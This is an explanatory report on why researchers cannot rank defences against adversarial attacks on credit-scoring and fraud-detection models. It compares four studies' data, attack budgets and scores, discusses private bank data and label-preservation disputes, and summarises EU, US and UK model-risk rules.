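Researchers have tested defences on different data, against different attacks, and with different limits and scores, so nobody can rank the results. Private data and methods borrowed from image research are among the well-documented causes, while others, including banks' reasons for keeping their defences secret, are guesses. The main EU, US and UK rules for these models don't prescribe a common test.

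### How scattered the research is

The best evidence comes from *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, the 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Between 24 February and 4 March 2025, they searched four databases for papers that mention adversarial attacks or examples together with "tabular data". They found 853 papers, of which 22 proposed a new attack and met their other criteria. They found another 31 by following citations and searching Google Scholar. These 53 papers appeared in 46 venues.

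Only five of the papers concern finance. They propose seven attacks, and the review's tables list public code for two of them. Across all subjects, code is public for 21 of 61 attacks. Most of the papers (44) consider whether an altered record is feasible, but only 13 cover all three of immutable fields, valid values and relationships between fields. Nineteen papers test their attack against a defence, and 15 of those try only one.

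Of the 61 datasets, 32 each appear in only one paper, which suggests that the research is fragmented. The number of venues is weaker evidence, since papers on loans, phishing and network security would naturally go to different places. *The Forgotten Domain*, a plain-language summary of the review, adds that the field has no central community.

But the reviewers left out papers mainly about defences, so their figures don't directly show how scattered defence research is. Their database search could also have missed finance papers that discuss loans or transactions without using the phrase "tabular data".

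The main source on defences in finance is the 2026 survey of financial AI by Zeng and colleagues. They warn that researchers have validated many defences only on simplified benchmarks, not under real financial operating conditions. They sort attacks into seventeen types but don't classify defences in the same way. Their account of the defences is also incomplete. Fursov and colleagues tested adversarial training and a detector that caught nearly all the purchases added to transaction histories, but Zeng and colleagues write that neither this study nor one on price series includes an effective defence.

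In the FraudBench paper, Zeng and colleagues also call the research on attacks against fraud models fragmented. That paper and the survey share three authors, so they aren't independent evidence.

### Four studies side by side

The table compares the designs of four studies: the Twente credit study by Niewzwaag and colleagues, FraudBench, the Feedzai card study by Melo and colleagues, and the Milan study of bank transfers by Paladini and colleagues.

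| Study | Data | Attacks | Limit on the attacker | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twente | 396,030 public Lending Club loans | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, noise | For FGSM and PGD, 0.1 of a field's range, in six fields | ROC AUC |
| FraudBench | A tenth of each of four public datasets | CAPGD, Square Attack | 0.1 standard deviations per numeric field | PR-AUC and feasible flips |
| Feedzai | 34 million private card payments | Greedy search over raw payment fields | Up to 100 cost points | ROC AUC up to 1% false alarms |
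| Milan | 476,000 private bank transfers | Simulated theft campaigns | What the attacker's copy or substitute of the bank's model accepts | Euros stolen |

Even the same attack budget can allow changes of different sizes in different studies. Suppose revolving credit balances run from zero to $200,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000. A budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change a balance by $20,000 in the Twente study but by only $2,000 in FraudBench. Feedzai's cost points don't convert into either scale.

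PR-AUC also depends on how common fraud or default is. The fraud model in the earlier example had a precision of 12% on the card data. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would be 74% on IEEE-CIS, where 3.5% of payments are fraudulent, and 95% on FraudBench's loan data, where 20% of loans went bad. ROC AUC doesn't change with the share of bad cases, but it can't be converted into the amount stolen, which depends on how many customers the thief targets and for how long.

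Success rates can be just as hard to compare. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 bad loans, and an attack gets 35 of those 70 approved. One researcher could report a success rate of 50%, because the attack overturned half of the refusals. Another could report 65%, because the model now approves 65 of the 100 bad loans. A third could report the model's accuracy as 35%, because it still refuses 35 of the 100.

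*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* lists several further measures, such as F1 scores and evasion rates. Only one of the 53 papers measured success by the money a bank would lose. The incompatible budgets and scores are therefore a documented reason for the lack of an agreed defence, and they alone are enough to prevent a ranking.

### Private records and public data with hidden fields

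Banks keep transaction records private, and the survey of financial AI names this as an obstacle to reproducing results. Outsiders can't rerun the Feedzai or Milan experiments on the original data, so they can't test another defence under the same conditions.

The public card dataset with 0.17% fraud replaces most of the original fields with 28 principal components, each a weighted sum of those fields. If a thief changes one original field, several components may change together in fixed proportions. Researchers don't have the weights, so they can't tell which combinations of component values a real payment could produce. FraudBench therefore defines no rules for this dataset.

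Private and anonymised data do less to explain the lack of an agreed defence in credit scoring than in fraud detection. Lending Club's loan data are public and have named fields, yet studies that use them report very different ROC AUCs even without an attack. Sharing more data would help fraud research, but it wouldn't alone make results comparable.

### Models that suit the defence

Zeng and colleagues describe gradient-boosted trees as a common choice for fraud detection in production, although they don't count how many firms use them. Much of the research on adversarial training uses neural networks instead, because PGD needs gradients.

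In the Twente study, Niewzwaag and colleagues note that random forests and gradient boosting consistently outperform traditional credit models. They still chose a neural network as their baseline, partly because it is compatible with adversarial training. They tested no tree models, so the results are of little use to a lender that uses XGBoost.

The mismatch is documented, but its effect on agreement is inferred. Gerlach and colleagues compared several kinds of robust tree, but no study has compared those trees with adversarially trained networks under the same feasible attacks. Without that comparison, a lender can't tell whether to strengthen its trees or replace them with networks.

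### What image research did not settle

Most gradient attacks on tabular data are adaptations of image attacks, and 34 of the 53 papers in the systematic review use a norm as an attack objective. The reviewers found only one defence designed specifically for tabular data among those the papers tested.

Simonetto and colleagues proposed that defence in 2021. The model's owner adds columns to each record, calculated from existing fields. For example, a column could be 1 if exactly one of income and loan amount is above average, and 0 otherwise. An attack that moves the income across the average without updating the column would produce an invalid record, but an attacker who knows the rule can change both. And if the lender calculates the column from the application form, every real application will satisfy the rule, so the check probably wouldn't catch a borrower who overstates income on the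 form.

Image researchers have a shared test, so borrowing from their work doesn't fully explain the disagreement. RobustBench, a public benchmark for image classifiers, fixes the attacks and how much they can change each image, so that results are comparable. A small change can alter the correct label of a loan record but not of a picture, which is partly why a shared test works for images.

Researchers disagree about whether altering a record counts as an attack if the alteration also changes the correct label. Only 6 of the 53 papers consider whether the original label is still correct after the record is altered. For example, if a borrower's employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed", a refusal may be correct. Kireev and colleagues argue that attacks on tabular data need not preserve the label, because the threat is real whenever the attacker gets the desired decision with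 a feasible record.

This disagreement matters for adversarial training, which labels the altered record with the original outcome. Suppose a past borrower defaulted on a loan of 10,000, and the attack lowers the amount to 9,000. Labelling the altered record as a default assumes that the borrower would also have failed to repay the smaller loan. If that is often untrue, the model learns to reject applicants who would repay. The original label is safer when the attack overstates income, because the borrower's real finances haven't changed.

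Researchers also don't agree on how to judge whether an altered record is plausible. Eleven papers consider this, but one team measures the distance to the nearest training record, while others only round values that should be whole numbers and keep values within range.

### Separate fields and secret defences

Some attacks in finance have little to do with loan forms or card payments. The survey by Zeng and colleagues covers identity checks, where a criminal can use face-swapping software to pass a video check and open an account. They recommend checking that the video comes from a real camera, which wouldn't help a lender detect a false income. People who work on credit, payments, trading and identity checks therefore have practical reasons to publish separately.

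The clearest evidence that researchers overlook related work comes mainly from cybersecurity. Of the 14 attacks in the systematic review that train a model to generate altered records, 12 use generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. The reviewers found that many of the papers don't compare their methods or refer to one another.

In finance, the evidence that researchers have too little contact with each other is anecdotal. For example, two unrelated projects are both called FraudBench, and the Twente paper makes a mistake about the study by Sarkar and colleagues. More contact would probably prevent mistakes like these, but we can only guess that it would have led to an agreed defence.

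Banks' reasons for not publishing their defences are the least documented cause. They may fear that attackers would study the details, competitors would copy the defences or regulators would ask about the weaknesses. Banks were not asked for their reasons in any of these studies.

Secrecy also gives limited protection. The survey describes keeping model designs secret as a common but insufficient way to manage model risk, because attacks developed on a substitute model can transfer to the real one, as some did to Sony's production model. A bank could publish how well a defence worked without publishing the model. Feedzai's researchers came close when they described their method and reported relative gains but kept the transactions private.

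### What the rules require

A regulator could make results comparable by requiring every firm to run the same test. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a defence against adversarial examples, but it doesn't prescribe a test.

The EU AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify which attacks to test against, what perturbation budget to use or what result counts as a pass.

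Technical standards are meant to supply more detail, and a provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had not finished the standards by November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and gave the delay as a reason.

The postponement is now law. A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), dates the amendments to 27 July 2026. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the rules for credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Act also has a grace period for some systems already on the market, so some credit models may not have to comply even then.

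On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve expects the new version to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, according to its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. It should therefore cover most credit and fraud classifiers.

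The US guidance gives banks more freedom and sets no common test. It creates no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they may act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models among the documents the regulators withdrew. The regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI models, which could lead to more specific guidance.

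The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks covered by its model risk principles, which took effect in May 2024, to test their models and have them independently validated, but the principles don't prescribe an adversarial test. A bank could therefore report only the more favourable score it gets by filtering out invalid attacks. A supervisor might object, but none of these rules or principles expressly forbids it.

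### The case against expecting one defence

The research is less fragmented than it was. The review *The Forgotten Domain* described benchmarks as almost non-existent, but TabularBench already offered shared attacks and a public ranking of neural networks. The study of tabular foundation models reused TabularBench's models. FraudBench, published after the review, adds a tree model and data in which fraud is rare, and its code is public.

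Neither benchmark can yet settle the question, because neither tests trees trained to resist attack. FraudBench also splits each dataset at random, so a fraud model can train on payments made after those it is tested on. Because fraudsters change their methods over time, a random split can make a defence look more effective than it would be against later fraud. Feedzai's researchers tested their model on later weeks than those it trained on, which is closer to how a bank would use it.

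A single defence may also be the wrong goal, because firms work under different constraints and face different attackers. A card issuer has to decide in a fraction of a second, whereas a lender may have time to check a suspicious income against payslips. A trading firm faces attackers with enough capital to place large orders. Of the 19 papers in the review that tested any defence, 18 used some version of adversarial training. But a payment firm and a lender could both use it and still need different training examples, limits and model types.

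Researchers could still agree on much of the evaluation:

- For each public dataset, they could share one list of the fields an attacker can change and the rules a valid record must obey. LCLD already has a list like this.
- Alongside ε, they could report the largest change in ordinary units, such as $2,000 of income.
- They could attack every defended model afresh, with at least one attack that knows the defence and one that doesn't need gradients.
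- They could report how much fraud or default each model catches at the same false-alarm rate, with and without the defence and with and without an attack.

Each firm would still have to set its own values for the decision threshold, the cost of a missed fraud and the cost to an attacker of each change. A bank could run the shared code on its private records and publish only the scores. Outsiders couldn't check those scores without access to the data, so an independent auditor or supervisor would need to repeat at least some of the tests.
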